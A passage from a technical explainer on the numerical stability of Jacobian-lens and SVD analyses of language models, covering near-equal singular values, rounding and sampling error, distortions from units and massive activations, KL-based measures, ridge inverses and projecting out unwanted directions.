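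Ostrow and colleagues apply Wedin's theorem to the Jacobian lens. They split the lens into a part that all contexts share and the average of the context-specific parts, which they treat as the error. If the error is smaller than the gap after the k-th singular value, the sine of the largest angle between the lens's top k directions and the shared ones is at most error / (gap − error). With a gap of 0.5 and an error of 0.1, for example, that angle is at most about 14 degrees. Averaging over contexts can also narrow the gaps by flattening a steep spectrum.

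Nearly equal singular values can also swap ranks without their vectors mixing. Ostrow and colleagues derived the lens for an ideal predictor of artificial sequences with two independent hidden states, and gradually made one state last longer. The lens's top direction switched from one state to the other when their singular values became equal. In trained transformers, the switch happened close to the predicted point. The first singular vector can therefore represent different things in two models or for two prompts, so matching vectors by direction is safer than matching them by rank.

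A subspace is only as stable as the gap between the singular values inside it and those outside it. In *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. They studied the Jacobian of the function that steers this process. Late in the process, a large gap separates the directions in which realistic pictures vary from the rest. Among the directions in which pictures vary, they expect few sharp gaps with realistic data, because each group of directions has its own value and the spectrum declines smoothly. If a cut-off falls in the middle of such a decline, even a small error would mix the vectors on either side of it.

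### A dispute over GPT-2's weight matrices

The question of mixing came up in an online discussion of an analysis of GPT-2 medium. The analysis computed the SVD of weight matrices, including those that determine what each attention head reads and writes, and translated the singular vectors into lists of words. Many of the lists had a clear theme, such as journalism or social media.

A commenter pointed out that a little noise mixes singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal. In the published plot for one attention head, nearly all the values seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. If so, the individual vectors within each group would be arbitrary, and only the group's span would be meaningful.

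One of the analysts agreed with the principle but replied that the plot was misleading. The matrix has rank 64, and the steep drop after the 64th value had compressed the first 64 values on the logarithmic scale. In a corrected plot, the values declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause instability.

The commenter was right about the mathematics, and the reply answers the objection for this matrix. Apart from rounding, a trained model's weights contain no measurement error, so even small gaps determine the singular vectors. But when singular values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, noise can disturb the vectors with smaller values more, because the bounds depend on absolute gaps. If 64 values were evenly spaced on that scale from 10 to 0.6, neighbours would differ by about 4%, which is a gap of 0.4 at the top and 0.03 at the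 bottom. An error of 0.05 would barely disturb the top vectors but could thoroughly mix the bottom ones.

Errors of that kind matter when we ask whether a second training run would produce the same directions, which we cannot determine from the spacing of one model's singular values. These errors also matter for averaged Jacobians, which researchers estimate from a sample of prompts, so the analyst's reply does not carry over to a Jacobian lens with a similar spectrum.

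### Rounding and the cost of squaring

Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits. According to Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the manual for the linear-algebra library LAPACK, the computed SVD is almost exactly the SVD of a slightly different matrix, and the difference is proportional to the largest singular value. Each computed singular value can therefore be off by roughly 10⁻⁷ times the largest one, or somewhat more for big matrices. If the largest is 100, a computed value of 50 is accurate to many digits, but one of 0.00001 may be entirely rounding error. The errors in the singular vectors again depend on the absolute gap between singular values.

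One exception is a bidiagonal matrix, which can be nonzero only on the diagonal and one line next to it. Netlib has a routine that computes even the tiny singular values of such a matrix to nearly full accuracy. SVD software usually converts an ordinary matrix to bidiagonal form first, but the conversion introduces errors, so this accuracy is not guaranteed for a Jacobian.

Computing the singular values from JᵀJ is much less accurate than computing the SVD of J directly. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squares of the singular values, and rounding introduces errors of about 10⁻⁷ of the largest eigenvalue. Singular values below about 3 × 10⁻⁴ of the largest are therefore lost in rounding error, a threshold about 3,000 times as high as with the direct method.

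For example, if J has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001), its smallest singular value is about 0.00005. A direct SVD in single precision can compute this value to within about 1%. The corresponding eigenvalue of JᵀJ is about 0.0000000025, but rounding can change the entries of JᵀJ, which are close to 2, by about 50 times that amount. The computed eigenvalue may even be negative, with no real square root.

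The Rayleigh–Ritz step of block power iteration has the same weakness, since it forms the small matrix (JQ)ᵀ(JQ), which squares the singular values of JQ. This doesn't harm the top few vectors. For a block that spans a wide range of singular values, taking the SVD of JQ directly avoids the squaring. Averages of JᵀJ over prompts cannot avoid it, so resolving the bottom of their spectrum requires double precision, which can resolve singular values down to about 10⁻⁸ of the largest.

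Double precision helps only if the whole calculation uses it, because converting a finished single-precision Jacobian adds digits without removing the errors. These errors also build up through the network. Golden's detached Jacobians reproduced the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision, which suggests that the practical floor is about ten times as high as the ideal one. Ostrow and colleagues computed their language-model Jacobians in single precision and kept only the top 100 singular values because the others might be noisy.

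### Averages over a limited number of prompts

For an averaged Jacobian, sampling error is usually far larger than rounding error. The error in each entry of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. Small errors in millions of entries can together produce sizeable singular values.

Under the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory, the singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers fill a continuous band whose edges depend only on the shape of the matrix and the typical size of its entries. For a square matrix with n rows and entries of typical size e, the band runs from 0 to 2e√n.

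Suppose a Jacobian has 4,096 rows and columns, each entry varies between prompts by about 0.01, and a researcher averages over 1,000 prompts. Each entry of the average is then off by about 0.0003. If the errors are independent, they form a matrix with singular values of up to 0.04. Directions that are exactly null in the true average then have singular values spread between zero and about 0.04, and their order within that range depends on which prompts happened to be sampled. With 100,000 prompts, the range would still extend to 0.004.

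The noise fills the bottom of the spectrum and hides any gap below 0.04. It can make an average of low-rank Jacobians appear to have full rank. The Jacobian of a single prompt has no sampling error because it is not an estimate.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) uses the same Marchenko–Pastur law as a baseline for weight matrices, because their spectrum follows it before training, when the weights are random. The paper compares this baseline with the trained weights of BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In all three models, some types of matrix deviate substantially from the law and others stay close to it. The paper interprets the deviations as a sign of where training has stored relevant features.

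The baseline is less exact for averaged Jacobians because the errors in their entries are not independent. Prompts differ in topic, language and style, and each difference probably shifts many entries together. This concentrates the error in fewer directions, some of which can have singular values above the predicted band and be mistaken for real structure. To estimate the error more directly, one can split the prompts at random into two halves, average the Jacobians in each half, and take half the difference between the two averages. The resulting matrix is typically about as large as the error in the full average, so any singular value of the full average that does not clearly exceed this matrix's largest singular value is suspect.

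Some methods add further noise by estimating the Jacobian from random vectors. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) estimates the Jacobian lens without computing every row. It draws a random vector c at the final layer, uses one backward pass to compute Jᵀc for every earlier layer, and multiplies each result by cᵀ. The average of these products over many random vectors approaches Jᵀ, because the average of ccᵀ approaches the identity matrix.

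It approaches the identity slowly. For N random vectors with n coordinates each, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues of the average of ccᵀ between

(1 − √(n/N))² and (1 + √(n/N))².

If J were the identity, all its singular values would be 1. An estimate of it from random vectors would have singular values between 0.25 and 2.25 with four times as many vectors as coordinates, and between 0 and 4 with equal numbers. With fewer vectors than coordinates, the estimate would contain false null directions. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, 1,000 prompts with four random vectors each give 4,000 vectors, slightly fewer than one per coordinate. Such an estimate may be good enough for reading out words but not for finding a null space. Computing one backward pass per output coordinate eliminates this noise.

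The paper checks that the lens at the last layer equals the model's own readout. That layer could also be used to measure the noise in a Jacobian estimate. The true Jacobian there is the identity, whose singular values all equal 1, so any spread in the estimated singular values comes from the random vectors used in the estimate.

### How to recognise the problem

Instability usually shows up when a researcher repeats a calculation with something changed that should not matter.

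| Symptom | Likely cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors change with the random start of an iterative method | Too few updates, or nearly equal singular values | More updates; reporting the subspace instead of its vectors |
| Vectors of an average change with a new sample of prompts | Sampling noise, nearly equal singular values, or both | More prompts; reporting the subspace |
| Small singular values change between single and double precision | Rounding | Double precision throughout; avoiding JᵀJ |
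| A computed nudge has huge coefficients that cancel | Division by small singular values | A truncated inverse, or a ridge inverse, which damps the division |

When two runs give different singular vectors, comparing the subspaces those vectors span shows whether the runs still found the same subspace. If the columns of V and V′ are the singular vectors from the two runs, the singular values of VᵀV′ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. In the example with singular values 1 and 0.99, each vector has a cosine of 0.85 with its counterpart, but both singular values of VᵀV′ are 1 because the two pairs span the same plane. Comparisons of single vectors should use the absolute value of the cosine, because its sign is arbitrary.

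Agreement between runs shows only that the result is stable to whatever changed between them. *An exploration of the J-lens* searched for influential directions using a measure of influence that rules out an ordinary SVD, so it ran the search from three starting points. The vectors nearly always agreed closely, and in the middle layers they were practically identical. This shows that the search had converged, but a different sample of text could still have produced different vectors.

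Changes between prompts are also harder to interpret than changes between random starts, because a network may really respond differently in different contexts. When results are averaged over prompts, adding more prompts helps to distinguish these real differences from noise. Disagreement between two random samples of the same kind of text is noise if it shrinks as the samples grow. If a difference between recipes and program code persists however many of each are added, it is a property of the network.

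Cancelling coefficients are the easiest symptom to spot. In the example with condition number 402, the nudge that raises the second output by 1 is (−100, 100). Its first part alone would change the outputs by (−100, −100) and its second part by (100, 101), which add up to the intended (0, 1). In a real network, nudges this long are far outside the range in which the Jacobian is accurate. If the actual response to either part differs from the prediction by 1%, the error in the sum is as large as the intended effect.

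## How units and outlier directions distort the ranking

Errors in the Jacobian distort the bottom of the spectrum most, but the top can be misleading even when the Jacobian is exact. The SVD measures perturbations and their effects by Euclidean length, so a coordinate with an unusually large scale can dominate the top singular directions while hardly affecting the text the model writes.

### The same network in different units

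A Jacobian with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 10 and 1, so the first input direction ranks first. If the network's next step multiplies the two outputs by fixed gains of 1/30 and 1, the effects after that step are about 0.33 and 1, so the second direction ranks first.

Inputs raise the same problem. Suppose one activation typically varies by 10 and another by only 0.1, and a unit change to the first changes the output by 1 while a unit change to the second changes it by 20. Typical variation in the first activation then changes the output by 10, compared with 2 for the second. The Jacobian still gives the second more weight, because its entries measure the effect of a unit change.

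A change of coordinates can erase the ranking entirely. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates leaves the model's behaviour the same if the next step undoes it. If J is invertible, we can use h′ = J h as the new coordinates. The Jacobian from h′ to the output is then the identity matrix, so all its singular values are 1.

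A ranking that survives such changes needs an explicit measure of size on each side. Let M be a matrix for which yᵀM y is the squared size of an output change y. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary along each direction and how they vary together. The search for the most influential nudge d becomes

maximise dᵀJᵀM J d subject to dᵀC⁻¹d = 1.

The constraint allows longer nudges in directions where activations vary more. In the example with sensitivities 1 and 20, C has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The nudges (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) both satisfy the constraint, and the search picks the first. If M and C are identity matrices, the problem reduces to the ordinary SVD.

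An SVD also solves the general problem. Factor M as LᵀL, let C^(1/2) be the symmetric matrix whose square is C, and write d = C^(1/2) z. The constraint then says that z has length one, and the quantity to maximise is the squared length of

L J C^(1/2) z.

The right singular vectors of L J C^(1/2) give the best choices of z, and multiplying them by C^(1/2) turns them back into nudges. In new coordinates h′ = A h, the nudge d becomes A d, J becomes J A⁻¹ and C becomes A C Aᵀ. These changes cancel in both the objective and the constraint, so the ranking stays the same. Standardising each activation, as in the neutrino study, uses only the diagonal of C and so ignores correlations between activations.

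### What counts as a large change in the output

For a language model, the simplest choice is M = I, which measures the length of the change in the final residual stream. But the model then normalises the residual stream, which includes multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain, and applies the unembedding. If G is the diagonal matrix of these gains and W is the unembedding, M = G WᵀW G approximates the length of the change in the logits.

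Logit length can also distort the ranking, because a long change in the logits may barely affect the probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet adding 0.01 to each logit in a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives a change of length 4.5. Logit length also gives very unlikely words as much weight as likely ones. Suppose two words each have a probability of about one half and a third has a probability of one in a million. A change of (0.1, −0.1, 0) in their logits has length 0.14 and moves about 5 percentage points of probability from the second word to the first. A change of (0, 0, 1) has length 1 but only raises the third word's probability to about three in a million.

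The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, avoids both faults. For a small nudge it is approximately

½ × the variance of the logit changes,

where each word counts in proportion to its current probability. Equal shifts have no variance and so count as zero. In the example, the first nudge gives a KL divergence of 0.005 and the second gives less than 0.000001. The corresponding matrix is M = G Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ) W G, where p lists the probabilities, and JᵀM J is then the Fisher information matrix at the earlier layer.

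Picozzi tested this approximation on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The measured divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000. The approximation therefore works well for small nudges, but the test does not cover the much larger ones that researchers use for steering.

KL divergence also depends on how certain the model is. If the two likely words have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.5 each, the nudge (0.1, −0.1) produces about 25 times less divergence, although it changes the logits by the same amount. A direction can therefore rank low because the model was already sure of its answers on the sampled prompts. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) adds that the top eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix matter for the current prediction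 but need not be important to the model's representations as a whole.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) also prefers the Fisher measure, because ordinary length ignores the output distribution. However, the Fisher measure fully captures distance between activations only if every direction along which they vary affects the output probabilities. A null direction has length zero under this measure, so two activations that differ only along it count as identical.

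Researchers can also measure one output property and ignore the rest. Liu and colleagues choose a direction v in the output, such as the one that raises a particular word's logit, and compute the length of vᵀJ. This corresponds to M = vvᵀ, which leaves only one input direction with a non-zero singular value. That direction is Jᵀv, which takes a single backward pass to compute.

| Measure of the output change | M | What can mislead |
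|---|---|---|
| Length in the final residual stream | I | Coordinates that the final gains shrink |
| Length in the logits | G WᵀW G | Equal shifts and words that hardly ever occur |
| KL divergence | G Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ) W G | Prompts on which the model is already certain |
| One chosen property | vvᵀ | All effects on other properties count as zero |

### Uneven gains in Gemma-4-31B

The exploratory study of Google's Gemma-4-31B encountered the first two of these problems in turn. It used the Jacobian lens, whose matrix stops at the final residual stream, to look for the directions that most influence each layer's average effect on the output. The first version of the analysis applied the unembedding directly and left out the gains, which shrink some coordinates about 30 times as much as others.

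If the model's final gains shrink a coordinate by a factor of 30, earlier layers have to write 30 times as much into it to have the same effect on the logits. The coordinate therefore seems extremely sensitive when measured before the gains are applied.

The author noticed the problem when comparing layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 that compares the similarities among one set of vectors with those among another. Without the gains, the map of layer similarities looked clearly wrong, and a few directions accounted for nearly all the variance. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If 8 of 5,000 uncorrelated coordinates have size 30 and the rest have size 1, the eight contribute 8 × 30² = 7,200 to the total squared length, and the others contribute 4,992. CKA squares each coordinate's contribution, so the eight make up more than 99.9% of what it compares.

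Applying the gains produced a pattern similar to the one Anthropic had reported for its own models, with an early block of similar layers, a long middle block and a short final one. Leaving out the gains but dropping the eight largest channels gave almost the same result. The similarity to Anthropic's pattern is weak evidence that the correction is right, because the author knew what to expect. Steering is a better test. The top directions from the version without gains had little effect when added to the model's activations, as they should if only the units had put them at the top.

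The second problem was that, even with the gains, almost every top direction in the early layers slightly raised the logits of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the sample of text. Logit length was therefore replaced with a measure based on KL divergence.

Averaging the KL divergence gave too much weight to outliers, so the author averaged its square root, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the logit changes. Suppose one direction produces a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 contexts, and another produces 20 in one context and 0 in the rest. The second direction ranks first by average variance (4 versus 1) but second by average standard deviation (0.2 versus 1). Unlike the average variance, the average standard deviation can't be written as dᵀ(matrix)d, so the author had to search for the directions by repeated optimisation instead of using an SVD.

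The top direction at layer 30 seems to concern the kind of document the model is writing. Its positive side promotes British spellings such as "favourite" and "colour", and is also close to the vectors for words of judgement and feeling such as "probably" and "splendid". Its negative side promotes business vocabulary such as "leveraging" and "cybersecurity". When the model continued an encyclopedia-style text about an English village, it wrote about the parish, the manor and the family that owned it with the positive direction added, and about new homes and businesses with the negative direction. When asked to fill in a profile card, it invented a gentle Hungarian schoolteacher with the positive direction and an American cancer specialist with the negative one.

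Strong steering in the positive direction produced old-fashioned prose, even in answer to a multiplication question. The author suggests that British spelling and accounts of personal experience may occur together in the training data because it contains so much older English literature. These interpretations are based on a few hand-picked continuations, which show that the direction changes more than spelling but not that document type best describes it.

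The author calls the analysis about 30% finished and left the interpretation section unwritten. The author concludes that the similarity among Gemma's early layers comes from using the wrong measure of influence, and suspects the same of the early block in Anthropic's models but could not check. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves that possibility open, but its experiment with mixed country names, which does not depend on the lens, found a change at about the layer where the early block ends. This supports a real boundary there but doesn't show that the earlier layers resemble one another. Settling that would require comparing Claude's layers again with a KL-based measure, which outsiders cannot do because the weights are not public.

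### Massive activations

On the input side, the most extreme differences in scale come from massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than those around them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. A perturbation of length one is tiny next to a value of 8,000 but may double an ordinary activation.

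According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel first identified such outlier dimensions in GPT-2 in 2021. Their paper called them "rogue dimensions". *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how they became a practical problem when engineers tried to store models' numbers in 8 bits. In large OPT and BLOOM models, the compressed version matched the original only if the engineers kept the outlier dimensions at higher precision.

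*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that massive activations arise in one layer, from the weights of its normalisation step and MLP, and that residual connections carry them through later layers. This agrees with Cancedda's finding that a single early MLP writes the very large vector at the marker that begins a text. The properties of these activations hardly change from one input to another. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they also appear early in small GPT and Pythia models and in vision transformers. When the researchers removed the residual connections, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not spread to later ones.

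Researchers still dispute whether the values serve a purpose. One hypothesis is that they are a side effect of using the residual stream both for intermediate work and for the answer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested this by training models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The outlier reappeared inside the new channel, in a fixed dimension at the first token, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier stronger. The paper takes this as evidence that massive activations are functional. The result makes a simple side effect less likely, but it doesn't show what the function is, and both models are small. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* cites work showing that massive activations and attention sinks often occur together but are not necessarily the same thing, so an explanation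 of one may not cover the other.

Massive activations also make it hard to define a typical input step. Suppose a coordinate is 8,000 at the first token of each 128-token text and 0 at all others. Its standard deviation across all tokens is about 704, so C implies a typical step of 704 along it, even though the coordinate doesn't vary at any given position. Computing C separately for the first token and for the rest avoids this error.

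Subtracting the mean also affects the ranking. If a coordinate always lies between 7,999 and 8,001, its variance is at most 1, but its average square is about 64 million. A nudge of 1 is then at least one standard deviation, the scale given by the covariance matrix, but only about 1/8,000 of the root mean square, the scale given by the matrix of average products E[hhᵀ], which does not subtract the mean. Covariance is the right choice for finding which naturally occurring differences between activations affect the output, while E[hhᵀ] is closer to what we need for predicting what would happen if we removed the component entirely.

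A direction can be highly sensitive yet contribute little to the current prediction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) used gradients of the prediction loss to rank directions in the middle layer of ten language models. Removing the activation's components along the top 128 directions caused a KL divergence of only 0.06 in Mistral-7B and 0.20 in Qwen3-14B. The components along these directions may usually be small, so that removing them changes the activation too little to have much effect, even in sensitive directions.

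Sampling error is a possible alternative explanation. For the larger models, Bell estimated the directions from 200 text samples, and two halves of the samples gave different subspaces, so the top 128 may not have included all the truly sensitive directions. But Bell used 2,000 samples for smaller models, and in two of them, TinyLlama and Phi-2, removing the top 128 directions also did far less damage than removing all the others. In the GPT-2 models, however, removing the top 128 did roughly twice as much damage as removing all the others.

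### Whitening and its inverse

Whitening rescales activations so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlations. It multiplies each centred activation by C^(−1/2), the inverse of C^(1/2). The search for influential nudges needs only C^(1/2) itself, so a direction with very little variance does no harm. The inverse enters when we want to know how strongly an activation expresses a direction d that the search has found. That coefficient is

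dᵀC⁻¹(h − mean),

and it has the same weakness as an inverted Jacobian, because C⁻¹ divides by small variances.

A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates each has a rank of at most 999, so it assigns zero variance to at least 3,097 directions and has no inverse. More data gives these directions some variance, but in models with massive activations that variance may be tiny compared with the largest variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of such models, while models without large outliers needed hundreds of directions.

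The usual remedy is a ridge term, a small multiple of the identity matrix added before inverting. In a direction with a variance of 0.0001, the plain inverse multiplies by 10,000. Adding a ridge of 0.01 reduces that factor to 99, but barely changes the factor for directions with a variance of 1 or more.

Anthropic uses a ridge in its template lens, which extends the Jacobian lens to words made up of several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. Anthropic averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages to get μ_w and computed

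t_w = (C + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ is the mean over all words. A result called Stein's lemma connects this to Jacobians. If activations followed a normal distribution and the probability of the word depended only on the activation, the average gradient of that probability would equal C⁻¹ times the covariance between the probability and the activation. The template would then approximate an averaged gradient without any differentiation. Anthropic notes that real activations are not normally distributed. The template lens nevertheless performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on single-token words and much better on longer ones.

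The ridge partly reintroduces the dependence on coordinates that C was meant to remove, because λI adds the same amount to every direction in whatever coordinates the researcher uses. Picozzi measured this effect in a related calculation that inverts JᵀMJ to find the nudge that achieves a given goal with the least KL divergence. He recovered the same nudge to within 10⁻¹² when he transformed the ridge matrix together with the coordinates, but the nudge changed substantially when he reset the matrix to the identity after each change. One way to avoid this for C is to shrink the estimate towards a second covariance matrix, measured on other text, which transforms in the same way.

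### When a few prompts dominate the average

Outliers can also come from the prompts. Anthropic reports that the Jacobians of single prompts or positions are sometimes heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest, and that the averaging method then matters. Suppose 999 prompts have a gain of 1 along direction A and 0 along direction B, while one prompt has 0 along A and 5,000 along B. The average gains are about 1 and 5, so a single prompt ranks B above A. Averaging JᵀJ increases the outlier's effect because it squares the gains, giving about 1 for A and 25,000 for B.

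Anthropic tried two kinds of filter. Within a prompt, it dropped the first few tokens and any position whose residual-stream vector was unusually long. Across prompts, it dropped Jacobians whose Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, was more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. The variants performed similarly on Sonnet 4.5.

Such a filter needs enough prompts to work, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. Among n prompts, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 2.8 for 10 prompts, so a filter set at three standard deviations cannot remove anything. For 1,000 prompts it is 31.6. Anthropic also tested taking the median of each matrix entry, which resists outliers even in small samples. But the result depends on the coordinates, so rotating the residual stream before taking medians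 and then rotating back can give a different matrix.

Early tokens mattered much more in the GPT-2 replication, whose author is a self-described beginner. Averaging over all positions, the lens placed the correct answer at a typical rank of 8,320 in the early layers. Leaving out the first 16 positions improved this to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 to 408. The logit lens still did far better, with ranks of at most about 40. A coding error is unlikely to explain the poor results, because the author confirmed that replacing the lens matrix with the identity gave exactly the logit lens and that the derivatives matched direct measurements. The derivative check required double precision because GPT-2's large late-layer activations obscured the small differences in single precision.

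The engineering analysis *Anthropic's J-Lens* found another sign of distortion in GPT-2 medium, even though it excluded the first 16 positions. The strongest channels of the averaged Jacobian had about ten times the gain of the residual stream's passed-through copy, and they favoured grammar and punctuation over content. Adding a multiple of the identity to the Jacobian (J + λI) improved the readout's agreement with the model's next-token predictions in every layer. At layer 12, agreement reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

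Most of this improvement was to be expected. As λ grows, the readout approaches that of the logit lens, because the final normalisation cancels the overall factor λ. Catching up with the logit lens therefore provides little evidence about J. Only the small lead at layer 12 suggests that J adds useful information. The analysis also relies on one model and, in places, on only 32 samples.

The GPT-2 replication also shows how outlier dimensions can make a lens look better than it is. All but the largest 1% of the entries in the averaged Jacobian were set to zero, in the hope of revealing a cleaner structure. The lens then beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers, having previously lost in all 11. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and all were generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions.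 The test measured how highly the lens ranked the model's own next token, and a readout that always favours common tokens scores well on that without using the prompt.

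## Removing a problematic subspace before interpretation

Researchers can remove directions they know reflect noise or the choice of units before interpreting the rest. Projection removes chosen directions from the Jacobian. Truncation and ridge damping leave the Jacobian unchanged but limit the influence of small singular values on its inverse. In the table, the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted input directions, the columns of R do the same for the unwanted output directions, and y is an output change whose cause we want to find.

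| Method | Formula | Failure it treats | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input projection | J(I − QQᵀ) | Known input directions that distort the ranking | Those directions are of no interest, and right angles are meaningful in the chosen units |
| Output projection | (I − RRᵀ)J | Output changes that should not count | The same, for outputs |
| Oblique projection | J(I − Q(BᵀQ)⁻¹Bᵀ) | Unwanted directions that correlate with the rest | A good estimate of the correlations, which set B |
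| Truncation to rank r | Σ (uᵢ·y / sᵢ) vᵢ for i ≤ r | Errors that inversion magnifies | Directions beyond r contain mostly noise |
| Ridge damping | Σ sᵢ(uᵢ·y) / (sᵢ² + λ) vᵢ | The same, without a sharp cut | Short nudges are more plausible than long ones |

### Projecting out input directions

The product QQᵀd is the part of a nudge d that lies in the unwanted subspace, so the projector P = I − QQᵀ keeps the rest. For example, to remove the direction q = (0.6, 0.8) from d = (1, 0), we compute q·d = 0.6. The part of d along q is 0.6q = (0.36, 0.48), and subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to q.

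The formula works only if the columns of Q are perpendicular. Directions from a Jacobian lens usually are not. *J-Comm* (2026), a method for passing internal states between language models, reports this about its own lens vectors. For example, suppose we want to remove the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which span the whole plane. Removing both from the vector (1, 0) should leave (0, 0). Subtracting the component along each direction separately gives (−0.64, −0.48) instead, because it removes their shared part twice.

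An SVD of the matrix whose columns are the unwanted vectors gives a Q with orthonormal columns. It also shows when some of those vectors are nearly duplicates. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) also span the whole plane, but they differ by only 0.001, which may be noise. One of the two singular values is tiny, and leaving its direction out of Q avoids removing (0, 1) by accident.

Projecting out a long list of unwanted vectors can remove too much. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that there are more lens vectors than residual-stream coordinates, so together they may span the entire stream. If they do, projecting out all of them would leave nothing to interpret. One of Anthropic's methods for editing activations uses only two lens vectors. It swaps an activation's components along the two vectors and leaves everything perpendicular to both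 unchanged.

### Projecting before or after the decomposition

Decomposing JP isn't the same as decomposing J and then deleting singular vectors. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), and suppose that the first input is the unwanted one. Projecting it out gives

JP with rows (0, 1) and (0, 2),

whose only non-zero singular value is √5 ≈ 2.24, along (0, 1). This is the correct sensitivity to the second input alone.

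If we decompose J first, both singular vectors are at 45 degrees to the unwanted input. Deleting (1, 1) leaves a sensitivity of 1 along (1, −1), and deleting (1, −1) leaves a sensitivity of 3 along (1, 1). Either way, half the squared length of the remaining vector still lies along the unwanted input.

Deleting singular terms and projecting out the unwanted subspace give the same result when right singular vectors of J span that subspace. If P is the projection that removes the subspace, JP then equals the sum of the remaining terms sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The results are close when the unwanted direction dominates so strongly that a right singular vector nearly aligns with it. For example, if J has rows (30, 0) and (3, 1), its first right singular vector is only 0.2 degrees from the first input direction. Deleting that vector's term leaves a singular value of 0.995, and projecting out the first input leaves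 1.

It is therefore better to project out a known nuisance, such as an outlier channel, before computing the SVD. Removing directions afterwards works better for noise in the directions with the smallest singular values, since the SVD identifies them.

Removing k directions with a projection P cannot increase any singular value of the Jacobian J. The i-th singular value of JP lies between the (i + k)-th and the i-th singular values of J. JP also has at least k zero singular values, one for each removed direction. These should not be counted as null directions of the network, because they come from the projection.

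### Projecting out output directions

Some changes in the output don't matter for the question at hand. For example, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With n logits, this unwanted direction is R = (1, 1, …, 1)ᵀ/√n, and multiplying J on the left by I − RRᵀ subtracts the average change from each logit's change.

Suppose the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps two inputs to the logits of two words. The most sensitive input direction, (1, 1), raises both logits by the same amount, so it has no effect on the model's choice between the words. Output projection removes this shared change, leaving the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The singular value along (1, 1) is now zero, and the most sensitive direction is (1, −1), with a singular value of 1.

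Output projection is the general search for influential nudges with M = I − RRᵀ. This gives the unwanted output directions zero weight, whereas a rescaling such as the final gains would only reduce their weight. Dropping the eight largest channels in Gemma was an output projection. Researchers can combine input and output projection by decomposing (I − RRᵀ)J(I − QQᵀ).

### Oblique projection

An orthogonal projector keeps vectors perpendicular to the unwanted subspace. This works poorly when activations are correlated, because a perpendicular direction can carry much of the same information. An oblique projector, I − Q(BᵀQ)⁻¹Bᵀ, also removes the directions in Q but keeps vectors perpendicular to the columns of B.

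Suppose two activations, measured from their means, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Let C be their covariance matrix and q = (1, 0). The vector (2, 2) is typical of such data. The result of removing the first activation depends on B and on what we want to remove.

| Removed direction Q | Kept vectors are perpendicular to | Result for (2, 2) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | q | (0, 2) | Sets the first activation to zero |
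| q | C⁻¹q | (1.6, 2) | Replaces the first activation with its best linear prediction from the second |
| Cq | q | (0, 0.4) | Also removes the part of the second activation that the first predicts |

The ordinary result, (0, 2), is an unusual combination for activations that normally rise and fall together, so a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network normally operates. Choosing B = C⁻¹q avoids this problem. Cq is the right direction to remove when no linear trace of the first activation should remain.

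The version with C⁻¹ is an ordinary projection in whitened coordinates, so researchers can whiten the activations, build Q there, project, decompose, and convert the vectors back. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a similar change of coordinates to measure how separate the directions for different languages are, not to remove them. It adjusts the inner product by a covariance matrix, so that ordinary angles in the new space reflect angles under the adjusted inner product.

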